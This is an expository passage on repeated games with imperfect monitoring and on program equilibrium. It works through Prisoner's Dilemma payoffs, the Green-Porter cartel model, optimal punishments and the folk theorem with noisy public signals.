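# Noisy Code Inspection and Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring

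## Two games in which a player acts on an unreliable view of the other

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the name and the story of two prisoners. Much of the research since then has been about when self-interested players could still cooperate.

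When players meet repeatedly, each can react to the other's earlier moves. When they meet only once but send computer programs to play for them, each program can react to the other's code. In both cases a player who defects can expect the other to defect in return, which makes cooperation worthwhile. The simplest models of both cases assume that the players see the moves or the code without error, but real players misread moves, and inspecting a program can give a wrong result. Economists have worked out in detail how such errors affect cooperation in repeated games. There is much less work on programs that meet once, and it is not obvious which of the results for repeated games apply to them.

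### The base game

Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games* (Block and Levine, 2015) uses the following payoffs, with Row's payoff first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Row defects** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 6 by defecting and 5 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for Row in both cases, so it "strictly dominates" cooperation. Column faces the same choice, so both defect, and each gets 1 instead of the 5 they would get if both cooperated. Row does not need to know whether Column is rational, or even what Column's payoffs are, to see that defecting is better.

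Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives two arguments for defecting besides dominance. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Defection is also the cautious choice, since it guarantees a payoff of at least 1 while cooperation can yield 0. Howard considers dominance the strongest of the three arguments.

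Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 5, whatever the other does, which simplifies later calculations. Players who take turns exploiting each other earn less than they would from mutual cooperation, because alternating between 6 and 0 averages only 3.

### Reacting to past moves

Repetition alone does not produce cooperation if both players know how many rounds they will play. In the last round, there is no later play to affect, so both defect. In the round before it, neither can change what will happen in the last round, so both defect again, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, shows that constant defection is then the only Nash equilibrium outcome.

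The argument fails when no round is known to be the last. Game theorists describe such a game with a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the current one. It can represent impatience or the probability that the game continues for another round, and the mathematics is nearly the same either way. A constant probability of ending differs from even a distant fixed deadline because a player who reaches round 1,000 still expects as many more rounds as he did in round 1.

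One strategy that supports cooperation in this setting is grim trigger. A player who follows it cooperates until someone defects and then defects for ever. Whether this is enough depends on δ, and the critical value is easy to find. It helps to express payoffs as averages per round, in which the current round has weight 1 − δ and all later rounds together have weight δ. A player who keeps cooperating with a grim-trigger partner averages 5. A player who defects gets 6 now and at best 1 in every later round, which gives an average of

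6(1 − δ) + 1δ = 6 − 5δ.

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 5 ≥ 6 − 5δ, that is, when δ is at least 1/5. At δ = 0.9 the defector averages 1.5, far less than the 5 he would get by cooperating. At δ = 0.1 he averages 5.5, so the threat of punishment does not deter him. The threshold is low because defecting gains only 1 now and loses 4 in every later round. In Rasmusen's own example, where defection doubles the payoff from 5 to 10 and the punishment payoff is 0, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1/2.

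A player's continuation value is the average payoff he expects from the rest of the game after a given history. Under grim trigger it is 5 as long as nobody has defected and 1 once someone has, and this difference is the only deterrent to defection.

Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's previous move. If someone defects once against tit-for-tat and then plays it himself, his payoffs alternate between 6 and 0, starting with 6. With the payoffs above, this is worse than steady cooperation whenever δ exceeds 1/5, the same threshold as for grim trigger. But a victim who retaliates against the first defection also gets alternating payoffs, so if he is patient he would do better to overlook the offence and return to mutual cooperation. Tit-for-tat therefore generally fails the stricter test of "subgame perfection", which requires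 that a strategy remain a best reply after every possible history, including histories that should never occur. Grim trigger passes this test because once both players have switched to permanent defection, neither gains by cooperating alone.

Cooperation is only one of many possible outcomes. The folk theorem, so called because nobody is sure who first proved it, covers the rest. Its reference point is the minimax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who defends himself as well as he can. In the base game this is 1, because a player can always defect. When players see all moves and are patient enough, every feasible combination of average payoffs in which each player gets more than his minimax payoff is an equilibrium outcome. (With three or more players a further condition applies, which ensures that the others can punish one player without punishing themselves.)

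Suppose Column cooperates in every round and Row only in every second round. Row averages about 5.5 and Column about 2.5. A patient Column will accept this if the alternative is 1 in every round. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, so the theorem shows that cooperation is possible but gives no reason to expect it. Rasmusen concludes that it means little to say that some behaviour arises in equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game, since almost any behaviour does.

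### Reacting to code

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the other's code and then picks an action in the base game, which the players play only once. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* builds on an observation that goes back to John von Neumann's work on computer design: a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare.

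The simplest cooperative program compares the opponent's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, the texts match and each player gets 5. If one player submits anything else, the texts no longer match, so the other program defects and the deviator gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, or a "program equilibrium".

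This is consistent with the dominance argument, which compares two actions while the other player's action stays fixed. In the program game the players choose programs, and changing one player's program can change what the other program does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related doubt about whether human players whose intentions are visible to others would carry out a cooperative intention if they would gain by ignoring it when the time comes. The doubt does not arise with programs, provided that a player cannot alter the program after submitting it. This commitment also makes the punishment credible, because players do not have to find punishing worthwhile when the time comes, as they did with tit-for-tat.

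Several people developed the idea independently. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) credits McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988) with the first versions, and Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz (2004) with later, more general ones. McAfee's paper was unpublished, and Howard learned of it only when his own article was about to go to print.

Tennenholtz lets each program refer to both texts, but Howard's program receives only the opponent's text, so it needs another way to recognise a copy of itself. It cannot store its full text for comparison, because the stored text would have to include a copy of itself, which would have to include another copy, and so on. Howard's solution is a program in two parts, a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the opponent's text begins with the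 quoted passage and that the rest is the same passage in quotation marks. Howard printed a 37-line working example in BASIC.

He also imagined a tournament between five copies of this program, which he named MIRROR, and five programs that always defect, with every program meeting every other once. With the base game's payoffs, each defector earns 1 in each of its nine meetings, never less than its opponent, for a total of 9. Each MIRROR program earns 5 against each of the four other copies and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 25.

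Tennenholtz extended the result to other games and other outcomes. His general program carries out an agreed plan if everyone has submitted the same text. If one player has submitted something else, the others' programs hold that player to the minimax payoff. The payoffs that players can reach in program equilibrium are then the feasible payoffs that give each player at least the minimax. This is a folk theorem for a game that lasts one round, and Tennenholtz notes its resemblance to the one for repeated games. A shared program can also reproduce the lopsided bargain from the repeated game. It cooperates for certain when Column runs it and with probability one half when Row does, which gives Row 5.5 and Column 2.5 on average. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, as mutual defection is in the repeated game.

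Tennenholtz's theorem has one feasibility condition that the repeated game does not need. His programs randomise independently, so they cannot, for example, use a shared coin toss to decide which of them defects. This rules out certain combinations of payoffs in some games, but none in the base game, because the effect of each player's cooperation on payoffs does not depend on what the other does.

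The exact-copy program is fragile. Howard noted that adding a few spaces to one line produces a different program that recognises only its own copies, so a population could divide into types that don't cooperate with one another because of trivial differences. He suggested comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Later designs, which Oesterheld discusses, don't compare texts but either simulate the opponent or search for a proof that it will cooperate.

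### Adding noise

Most judgements about what another player will do are prone to error, unlike a comparison of two short texts, which is practically free of it. Block and Levine have in mind poker players trying to guess from a face whether an opponent is bluffing, and interrogators trying to tell whether a suspect is lying. In their model each player adopts a "code of conduct", a rule that specifies how to act on each possible signal and also influences the signals other players receive. They treat computer programs as a special case.

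Two probabilities describe the quality of a player's information. The false-alarm rate, p, is the probability of a bad signal about a player who kept to the agreed behaviour. The detection rate, q, is the probability of a bad signal about a player who deviated. Block and Levine define them for reading another player's code of conduct, but they apply equally well to watching moves. In the repeated game, p is the chance that cooperation looks like defection, and q is the chance that defection looks like defection. In the program game, p is the chance that a program that follows the agreed rule is read as "bad", and q is the chance that a program that does not follow it is read as "bad".

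Perfect information means p = 0 and q = 1. If p and q are equal, the signal is uninformative, since it is bad equally often for honest players and for cheats. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.6, 10% of honest players look like cheats and 40% of cheats look honest.

It also matters whether both players see the same signal. A signal is public when they do, as when both follow the game on the same faulty scoreboard. They may both be wrong about a move, but each knows what the other has seen, so they can begin and end a punishment together. With private signals, each player doesn't know what the other has seen. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a model with private signals, in which each player infers the other's move from his own payoff, which varies by chance.

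When signals are private, the players can disagree about whether either has broken the agreement. Suppose both have kept to it, p is 0.1, and the two signals are independent, as in Block and Levine's examples. Both signals are good with probability 0.81 and both are bad with probability 0.01. In the remaining 18 percent of cases, one player gets a bad signal and the other gets a good one. The player with the bad signal cannot tell whether it is false, and the other player does not know that they are under suspicion.

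The errors so far have been in observation. Players can also make errors in acting, when someone who means to cooperate defects by accident. An observer who reports that defection is right. The player who defected may notice the mistake, and in a model by Robert Sugden, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, such players make up for it by being more cooperative in later rounds, whereas a player whose cooperation was misread doesn't know there is anything to make up for.

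In a repeated game, misreading a move and making the wrong move by accident can both do lasting damage, because players respond to these errors in later rounds. A single mistake can start a long exchange of retaliation between two tit-for-tat players. In a program game, each program responds to the other's code, so misreading that code can change its action, but an accidental action comes too late for anyone to respond to it. If two cooperating programs each have an independent one-in-ten chance of carrying out the wrong action, the players average 4.6 instead of 5, with no further loss from retaliation.

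The elements of the two games correspond as follows.

| Repeated game | Program game |
|---|---|
| The other player's past moves | The other program's code |
| Monitoring signal about the last move | Reading of the code, "good" or "bad" |
| p: cooperation looks like defection | p: a program that follows the rule gets a bad reading |
| q: defection looks like defection | q: a program that breaks the rule gets a bad reading |
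| Punishment in later rounds | The program's reply in the only round |

The two games differ considerably more than the last row suggests, because the program game has no later rounds. A player in a repeated game can wait for a second bad signal before reacting, stop punishing after a while, or punish for longer if the offence was tempting. A program that plays once reads the other program once and acts once. There is no discount factor, and the program can punish a player who breaks the rule only by defecting once.

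## Theorems on repeated games: the cost of punishing on a noisy public signal

Players who see the same public signal can coordinate a punishment, but they can't tell whether a bad signal came from a defection or from noise. Players would gain by defecting if bad signals were ignored, but punishing after every bad signal means sometimes punishing when no one has defected. The theorems below show how much these mistaken punishments reduce players' payoffs and whether more patient players can avoid the loss.

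### Price wars without cheating

The standard example is a cartel, a group of firms that agree to produce less to keep the price high. Each firm would earn more by secretly producing extra. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed that price wars can be part of a cartel that is working as intended. Economists had previously seen a sudden collapse in prices as a sign that the agreement had broken down.

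In their model, several firms sell an identical product. Each firm knows its own output and sees the market price, but not what the others produce. The price depends on total output and on a random change in demand that no firm observes, so a low price can mean either that someone overproduced or that customers bought less. The firms agree on a restricted output for each and on a "trigger price". If the price falls below the trigger, they all switch to their Cournot outputs, the amounts they would produce in the Nash equilibrium of a single period. After a fixed number of periods they return to the restricted outputs, whatever prices did in the meantime.

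A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. For the agreement to hold, the extra profit from producing slightly more must equal the extra expected loss from a price war. No firm then overproduces, and every firm can work out that the others are keeping to the agreement. So when the price falls below the trigger, they all know that weak demand was the cause.

The firms start a price war when prices are low, even if they are confident that nobody cheated. If they let low prices pass in such cases, each firm could overproduce without risk and would start to do so. Once the war has begun, no firm gains by staying out of it, because the Cournot output is its best reply while the others produce theirs. Some punishment is therefore unavoidable in Green and Porter's model, whereas in earlier models with perfect information, such as James Friedman's, the threat of punishment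 worked so well that no punishment ever took place.

The firms can reduce the cost by restricting output less. Porter showed in a companion paper that under the best agreement of this kind, they produce somewhat more than a monopoly would, even in normal times. They give up some profit, but they have less to gain by cheating, so they need fewer or shorter price wars.

Green and Porter's model applies to a stable industry in which firms choose only how much to produce and share all information except their own outputs. Because they sell the same product at the same price, they can't tell which firm may have broken their agreement. A price war hurts every firm, including those that kept to the agreement.

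Green and Porter's evidence from real cartels comes from American rail freight in the 1880s, an industry they thought fitted these conditions well. Porter had estimated a model of the Joint Executive Committee, a railroad cartel, with data for 1880 to 1886. His estimates correspond to roughly a 2.5 percent chance in each normal week of setting off a ten-week price war, or about one war a year. Green and Porter call this "presumptive evidence" for their theory. The approximate statistical method left out the observations that set off the wars, about one in fifty, and they could not rule out that this distorted the estimates for the war periods. Prices that alternate between two levels also don't show by themselves that nobody cheated, because a cartel that repeatedly collapsed and re-formed could produce a similar record. Green and Porter argue, however, that on the older view such instability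 should end as collusion dies out.

### Grim trigger with false alarms

We can use the base game to calculate how much the players lose by punishing on a noisy signal. Suppose that after each round both players see one public signal, which is bad with probability p if both cooperated and with probability q if one of them defected. Like the market price, the signal doesn't show which player defected. The payoffs of 5, 6, 1 and 0 are now averages, and a player learns nothing from his actual payoff that he can't learn from the signal.

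Let V be the average payoff when both players follow grim trigger and treat the first bad signal as a defection. The current round gives 5. Afterwards, with probability 1 − p, the signal is good and the players are back where they started, with value V. With probability p it is bad and they get 1 in every later round. So

V = 5(1 − δ) + δ[(1 − p)V + p × 1],

and solving for V gives

V = [5(1 − δ) + δp] / [1 − δ(1 − p)].

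The players' payoff is 5 without false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of p = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, it is about 3.76, which is about a quarter lower.

More patience makes this worse. The first false alarm comes on average in round 20, and both players defect in every round after it. Very patient players care almost entirely about those later rounds, so as δ approaches 1, the value of grim trigger falls to 1, the payoff from never cooperating.

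Green and Porter's temporary price wars avoid this. If a bad signal leads to one round of mutual defection and then a return to cooperation, the players average about 4.83 per round at δ = 0.9 and p = 0.05. This short punishment still deters defection if q = 0.5. A defector gains 1 in the current round, which has weight 0.1, so his per-round average rises by 0.1, but the higher risk of punishment lowers it by about 0.155.

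### The best that joint punishment can do

Even this punishment is harsher than necessary. To find the best rule, let V now be the highest average payoff the players can reach when they always act alike and are always punished together. Let X be the amount by which their continuation value falls after a bad signal. After a good signal, the continuation value should stay at V, since V is the highest value available and anything lower would needlessly reduce their payoff.

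Defecting gains 1 in the current round, which has weight 1 − δ. It also raises the probability of a bad signal from p to q, and the resulting fall in value has weight δ. Defection doesn't pay if

δ(q − p)X ≥ 1 − δ.

This is the incentive constraint. If both players cooperate, they get 5 now and lose X afterwards with probability p, so

V = 5(1 − δ) + δ(V − pX).

Moving the terms in V to one side gives

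V = 5 − δpX / (1 − δ).

The players want X to be as small as the incentive constraint allows, which is

X = (1 − δ) / [δ(q − p)].

When this goes into the equation for V, both δ and 1 − δ cancel, and what remains is

**V = 5 − p/(q − p).**

With p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, the best value is 5 − 0.05/0.45, or about 4.89, and greater patience does not raise it. More patient players can deter defection with a smaller fall in their average payoff, but a fall of any given size is also a larger loss to them relative to a single round's payoff, and the two effects cancel exactly.

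Patience does matter for whether the players can reach this value at all. The punishment can't push them below 1, because each can always defect, so V − X must be at least 1. Substituting the expressions for V and X turns this into

δ ≥ 1 / (1 + 4q − 5p).

For p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, the lower bound on δ is about 0.36, compared with 0.2 when signals are perfect. At the bound, the players need the harshest possible punishment, and grim trigger achieves the best value. Above the bound, grim trigger is too harsh, and they can soften it with a public coin toss after each bad signal. At δ = 0.9, they could switch to permanent defection with probability 0.063, or defect for a single round with probability 0.63. Both rules give them a value of 4.89.

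| δ | Value of grim trigger | Best value with joint punishment | Chance that a bad signal should end cooperation for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.81 | 4.89 | 57% |
| 0.9 | 3.76 | 4.89 | 6.3% |
| 0.99 | 1.67 | 4.89 | 0.58% |
| 0.999 | 1.08 | 4.89 | 0.057% |

*All values are for p = 0.05 and q = 0.5.*

Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, analyse this problem in a more general form. What counts is the likelihood ratio q/p, which measures how much more often a bad signal follows a defection than it follows cooperation. The best value is

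payoff from cooperation − (gain from defecting) / (q/p − 1).

In the example, q/p is 10 and the players lose 1/9 of a point per round. If p were 0.1 and q were 0.2, the ratio would be 2 and they would lose 1 point per round.

The two kinds of error therefore have different effects. If p is 0, there is no loss, even when the signal misses most defections. With p = 0 and q = 0.1, players with δ of at least 0.71 still average 5, because the threatened punishment never has to be carried out. False alarms are what make punishment costly. If q/p is 5/4 or less, no δ below 1 satisfies the lower bound, and joint punishment can't sustain cooperation at all. (Programs that meet once face a similar trade-off between p and q.)

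Taking turns at being punished doesn't help when the signal carries no information about who defected. Each player must expect to lose at least X after a bad signal, or he would defect, so the same calculation limits the average of the two players' payoffs. The players could also sometimes have one defect while the other cooperates, but that yields only 3 each on average.

Joint punishment can fail for other reasons too. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) study cartels in which each firm's sales are public but its prices are secret. In their model, punishments that treat all firms alike can't sustain collusion.

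### Releasing signals in batches

The bound assumes that players see each signal as soon as its round ends. To study changes in timing, Pearce and colleagues compare a lower interest rate (which makes players more patient), shorter periods between decisions, and a shorter delay before players see the accumulated information. With perfect monitoring, all three have the same effect because each makes the future count for more relative to the gain from a single defection. The effects differ when monitoring is imperfect, and players can do better if they get their information later.

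Suppose that the players see nothing for N rounds and then see all N signals at once. They punish only if every signal in the batch is bad. When both cooperate throughout, this happens with probability pᴺ, assuming that the signals are independent. A single defection raises it to pᴺ⁻¹q. Defecting in the first round of the batch is the most tempting, because the gain comes soonest, and it doesn't pay if

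δᴺpᴺ⁻¹(q − p)X ≥ 1 − δ.

Defecting more than once doesn't get around this, because a second defection raises the probability of an all-bad batch by more than the first did. The value of cooperating is now

V = 5 − δᴺpᴺX / (1 − δᴺ),

and with the smallest X that deters defection it becomes

V = 5 − [p/(q − p)] × [(1 − δ)/(1 − δᴺ)].

When N is 1, the last factor is 1 and the formula is the same as before. For very patient players the factor is close to 1/N, so batches of two cut the loss nearly in half and batches of three cut it to about a third. With p = 0.05, q = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, batches of two raise the average payoff from 4.89 to 4.94.

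Players lose less to punishment when one threat deters defection in several rounds. This works only if the players don't learn the early results. If they saw a good signal after the first round of a batch, they would know that this batch could no longer lead to punishment, and they would defect in the remaining rounds.

However, an all-bad batch is rare, so the punishment that follows it has to be severe. In this example, δ must be at least about 0.92 for batches of two and about 0.996 for batches of three. Patience can therefore help when signals come in batches, because it allows longer batches, which bring the payoff closer to 5.

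Very frequent information can be worse still. Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, consider two firms that sell the same good and compete by choosing quantities. If noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events, and the firms can respond to it quickly, they can't collude at all, even if they are punished separately or can pay each other.

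### Why optimal punishments go to extremes

A batch of signals, like a market price, can look mildly or very suspicious. It is generally inefficient to match the punishment to the strength of the evidence, with a small penalty for a slightly low price and a larger one for a very low price.

Suppose the bad signal in the example comes in two grades. When both players cooperate, it is "poor" with probability 0.04 and "very poor" with probability 0.01. When one player defects, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2. The two grades together are the same signal as before, with p = 0.05 and q = 0.5. But a very poor signal is 20 times as likely after a defection as after cooperation, while a poor one is only 7.5 times as likely.

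If the players punish both grades equally, they average 4.89. If they punish only very poor signals, p is 0.01 and q is 0.2, and the average rises to 5 − 0.01/0.19, or about 4.95. They now miss more defections, so each punishment must be larger. At δ = 0.9 the continuation value has to fall by about 0.58 instead of 0.25. The average is still higher because they carry out the punishment much less often.

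The same reasoning applies to a signal with many possible values. As long as a harsher punishment is available, the players can use it after the most suspicious signals and stop punishing after the least suspicious ones. They can repeat this until the punishment is the worst equilibrium. David Pearce's 1992 survey, which *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2010) quotes, explains that a milder punishment triggered by more signals usually does worse because those signals distinguish less well between good and bad behaviour.

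Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, used this idea to find the best symmetric agreements in Green and Porter's model, without assuming that firms use a trigger price and a price war of fixed length. An optimal agreement needs only two output levels and two sets of prices. The firms produce the first output until the price leaves the first set, then produce the second output until the price leaves the second set. After every period they start either the best equilibrium or the worst one.

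This also explains Porter's finding that the best price war within Green and Porter's class of rules often lasts for ever. The finding seems to conflict with the table above, where permanent defection after every bad signal is disastrous for patient players in the base game. Firms that watch a price can set the trigger so low that the price almost never reaches it. Players in the base game see only "good" or "bad" and can't make their test stricter, so they need the coin toss to make permanent defection rare.

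*Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1990) extended the result to a much wider class of games. Its method treats a repeated game as a single round in which each player's payoff includes a continuation value that depends on the signal. A set of values is "self-generating" if each value in it can arise from equilibrium play in one round followed by continuation values that are also in the set. Every value in such a set is an equilibrium value of the repeated game.

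The set containing only 1 and 4.89 is a small example from the base game. Players who defect now and expect 1 afterwards get 1, and neither gains by cooperating. Players who cooperate now can expect 4.89 after a good signal and a coin toss between 4.89 and 1 after a bad one. They get 4.89, and the chance of falling to 1 deters defection. Each value depends only on values in the set, so both are equilibrium values, and there is no need to check every history of the game.

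They prove in their "bang-bang" theorem that continuation values can always be chosen from the extreme points of the set of equilibrium values. When players are treated alike, these points are the best and worst values. Under further conditions, an efficient equilibrium must use them. They also prove that the set of equilibrium average payoffs doesn't shrink as δ rises. The collapse of grim trigger at high δ is therefore a weakness of that strategy, and patient players can avoid it by choosing a better one.

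### Partners who cannot tell who shirked

*An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) shows that the loss can persist even when players can adjust their behaviour more finely than the base game's two choices allow.

Two partners each choose how much effort to put into a project. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the sum of their efforts, up to a maximum of 1. Each partner gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Making an effort of a reduces a partner's payoff by ca², where c is a constant. Each partner sees whether the project succeeded but not how much effort the other made.

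In a single period with c = 2.8, each partner makes an effort of about 0.18 and gets a payoff of about 0.27. Both would be better off if each made an effort of about 0.36, since each would then get about 0.36. Each partner bears the full cost of his own effort but gets only half of the benefit, so neither chooses to work that hard.

Repetition could in principle solve this, since the partners can stop cooperating after a failure. But at the efficient effort the project still fails 29 percent of the time, and every failure has to count against both partners. By the method used for the base game, a punishment large enough to keep both at the efficient effort would reduce their average payoff to about 0.07, well below what they get without any cooperation.

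They can do better by working harder than is efficient. If each makes an effort of 1/2, the project is certain to succeed unless someone shirks. A failure therefore proves that someone shirked, and the partners can respond by returning permanently to the effort of the single-period game. They never have to carry out this punishment, but the extra effort reduces their gain, leaving each with 1 − c/4. When c = 2.8, each gets 0.3, and the threat deters shirking if δ is at least about 0.98.

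Radner and colleagues prove that when c is between 2 and 3, no equilibrium gives the partners an average of more than 1 − c/4, for any δ below 1. The proof also covers equilibria that treat the partners differently. When c is between about 2.79 and 3, this bound keeps equilibrium payoffs away from every efficient outcome, however unequal, that gives each partner at least 0. More patience doesn't close the gap, but the gap disappears if the players don't discount the future and care only about their long-run averages.

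They explain the gap by the rewards that hidden effort requires. A player whose effort is hidden must do better after a good outcome than after a bad one, and the two payoffs must average out to what he is supposed to get, so he needs more than that average after a good outcome. When both partners' efforts are hidden and the outcome doesn't show who was responsible, both need more at the same time. This is impossible if their average payoffs are already efficient, because efficient payoffs can't both rise.

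If only one player's effort is hidden, as when an employer hires a worker, punishment doesn't have to lower the players' total payoff. The employer can pay for the worker's reward out of his own share and get the money back when the worker is punished, so patient players can come as close to efficiency as they like. Partners can make similar transfers if the signal helps to show which of them shirked, and with enough patience they too can come close to full cooperation.

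## Theorems on repeated games: when patience restores full cooperation

In a wide class of games, transfers from the suspect to the other player can replace joint punishment. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) sets out what the public signal must reveal for this to work. When the signal meets these conditions, very patient players can come as close as they like to full cooperation, and to nearly every other outcome that perfect monitoring would allow.

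### What the signal has to distinguish

The theorem assumes two conditions on how actions affect the public signal. For a given set of prescribed actions, one for each player, the matrix Πᵢ has one row for each action player i could take and one column for each possible signal. Each entry is the probability of that signal when player i takes that action and the others take their prescribed actions.

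*Individual full rank* means that the rank of Πᵢ equals the number of player i's actions, |Aᵢ|. Then no row is a weighted combination of the others, so any change in player i's behaviour changes the distribution of signals.

*Pairwise full rank* concerns two players, i and j. Stack Πᵢ on top of Πⱼ. The condition is

rank of the stacked matrix = |Aᵢ| + |Aⱼ| − 1.

This is the highest possible rank because both halves contain the row in which everyone behaves as agreed. When the condition holds, no deviation by i produces the same distribution of signals as a deviation by j.

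The previous section's single public signal meets only the weaker condition. When both players are supposed to cooperate, Row's matrix has the rows (1 − p, p) for cooperating and (1 − q, q) for defecting, so its rank is 2 whenever p and q differ. Column's matrix is identical, so the stacked matrix still has rank 2. Pairwise full rank requires rank 3 when each player has two actions, so the signal would need at least three possible values.

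Now suppose both players see two public signals, one about each player's last move, with independent errors. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, the probabilities are as follows.

| | Both good | Bad about Row only | Bad about Column only | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |
| **Only Row defects** | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| **Only Column defects** | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.025 |

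No row is a combination of the other two, so the rank is 3 and pairwise full rank holds.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, gives a version of the theorem that fits the base game. It assumes that the feasible payoffs above the minimax form a region with an interior, and that every efficient combination of actions has pairwise full rank for every pair of players. If payoffs inside this region give each player more than some Nash equilibrium of the one-round game does, they are equilibrium payoffs of the repeated game for every δ close enough to 1. In the base game, this covers every payoff combination inside the feasible set in which each player gets more than 1.

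In other games, a player's minimax payoff can be lower than his payoff in any Nash equilibrium. To reach payoffs between the two, the others must be able to hold any player to his minimax, and the signals must reveal whether each punisher is carrying out the punishment. Individual full rank for the punishers is enough to meet the signal condition.

The equilibria in the theorem are "perfect public equilibria", in which players condition only on the public signals and their strategies are best replies to each other after every sequence of signals. Levine and colleagues also give a weaker condition, pairwise identifiability, for games with too few signals for full rank. It requires the rank of the stacked matrix to equal the sum of the ranks of the two separate matrices, minus 1. Songzi Du later found a mistake in the proof of a lemma about this condition. The lemma was still correct, and the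 three economists supplied a correct proof in an *Erratum*.

### Shifting payoffs instead of destroying them

The mechanism is easiest to see if the players can pay each other money after each round. Suppose each player pays the other 1/(q − p), about 2.22, whenever the signal about him is bad. Defecting gains him 1 but raises the chance of having to pay by 0.45, which costs him 1 on average, so he gains nothing. A slightly larger payment makes defecting strictly worse. If both cooperate, each expects to pay 0.11 per round and receive 0.11, so each still averages 5. With joint punishment, each would lose 0.11 because neither would receive what the other loses. A player who refuses to pay faces permanent mutual defection, which is enough to deter refusal if δ is at least about 0.36.

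Payments don't work with the single signal. If Row had to pay Column after a bad signal, Row would have more reason to cooperate, but Column could collect more often by defecting. Players can sometimes do better than joint punishment if their strategies also depend on their own past actions. Sannikov and Skrzypacz describe a technique from Kandori and Obara in which a player occasionally varies his own action to test the other, then interprets the signal based on what he did.

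Sannikov and Skrzypacz also describe a real cartel that switched from one kind of signal to the other. Producers of the amino acid lysine first tried to keep to a target price. Prices fell, and at a dinner in Chicago the European executives blamed the American firm ADM, which was in fact overproducing. An ADM executive replied that "one can point a lot of fingers". The cartel then had its trade association collect each company's output figures every month. A company that sold more than its share had to buy lysine from those that had sold less, which moved money from the suspect to the others without a price war.

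Players who can't use money have to make transfers through their later play. In the base game, Row can compensate Column by cooperating in a round in which Column defects, but compared with mutual cooperation this lowers Row's payoff by 5 and raises Column's by only 1. The players avoid most of this loss by keeping something like a running balance. A bad signal about either player moves the balance in the other's favour. They both cooperate while the balance is small, and use one-sided rounds only when one player has fallen well behind.

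The proof makes this precise with self-generating sets, which Abreu and colleagues introduced. Each pair of average payoffs is a point, with Row's payoff on one axis and Column's on the other. The disc centred at (4.74, 4.74) with radius 0.3 lies inside the feasible set. At its best symmetric point, each player gets about 4.952, more than the 4.89 that joint punishment allows. To support this point, the players need actions for the current round and continuation values that also lie in the disc.

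If both cooperate now, they get 5 this round, a little more than 4.952, so their continuation values can average slightly less. This leaves a gap between that average and the edge of the disc that is proportional to (1 − δ)/δ.

To deter defection, a bad signal about only one player must move an amount X from that player's continuation value to the other's. The incentive constraint is the same as for joint punishment:

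X = (1 − δ) / [δ(q − p)].

At δ = 0.997, X is about 0.0067. A bad signal about Row alone leaves Row with 4.945 and Column with 4.959. The transfers cancel on average, and neither player gains relative to the other when both signals are good or both are bad.

A sideways step from the edge of a disc ends outside it, because the edge curves away. For a small step of length X, the gap between the endpoint and the disc is roughly X² divided by the radius. The gap therefore shrinks with the square of 1 − δ, while the available room shrinks only in proportion to 1 − δ, so the room exceeds the gap once the players are patient enough.

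| δ | Amount shifted after a bad signal | Room needed because the edge curves | Room available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0224 | 0.00168 | 0.00068 |
| 0.997 | 0.0067 | 0.00015 | 0.00020 |
| 0.999 | 0.0022 | 0.000016 | 0.000068 |

*For p = 0.05 and q = 0.5. The last two columns measure distances at right angles to the edge.*

The shift is too large for this disc at δ = 0.99 but fits at 0.997. The other points on the edge need different current actions. Where Row's payoff is highest, for example, Row defects and Column cooperates. Defecting is Row's best reply, so he needs no incentive, and the players can reward or punish Column without changing Row's payoff. Near the bottom of the disc, both players can defect. The theorem guarantees that all the points can be supported once δ is close enough to 1, which makes the disc self-generating.

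Getting closer to 5 requires a smaller disc placed further into the corner of the feasible set. The smaller disc's edge curves more sharply, so the players must be more patient. With three or more players, checking the rank condition for each pair is enough, since transfers within a group can be built from transfers between pairs.

### How precise the signals have to be

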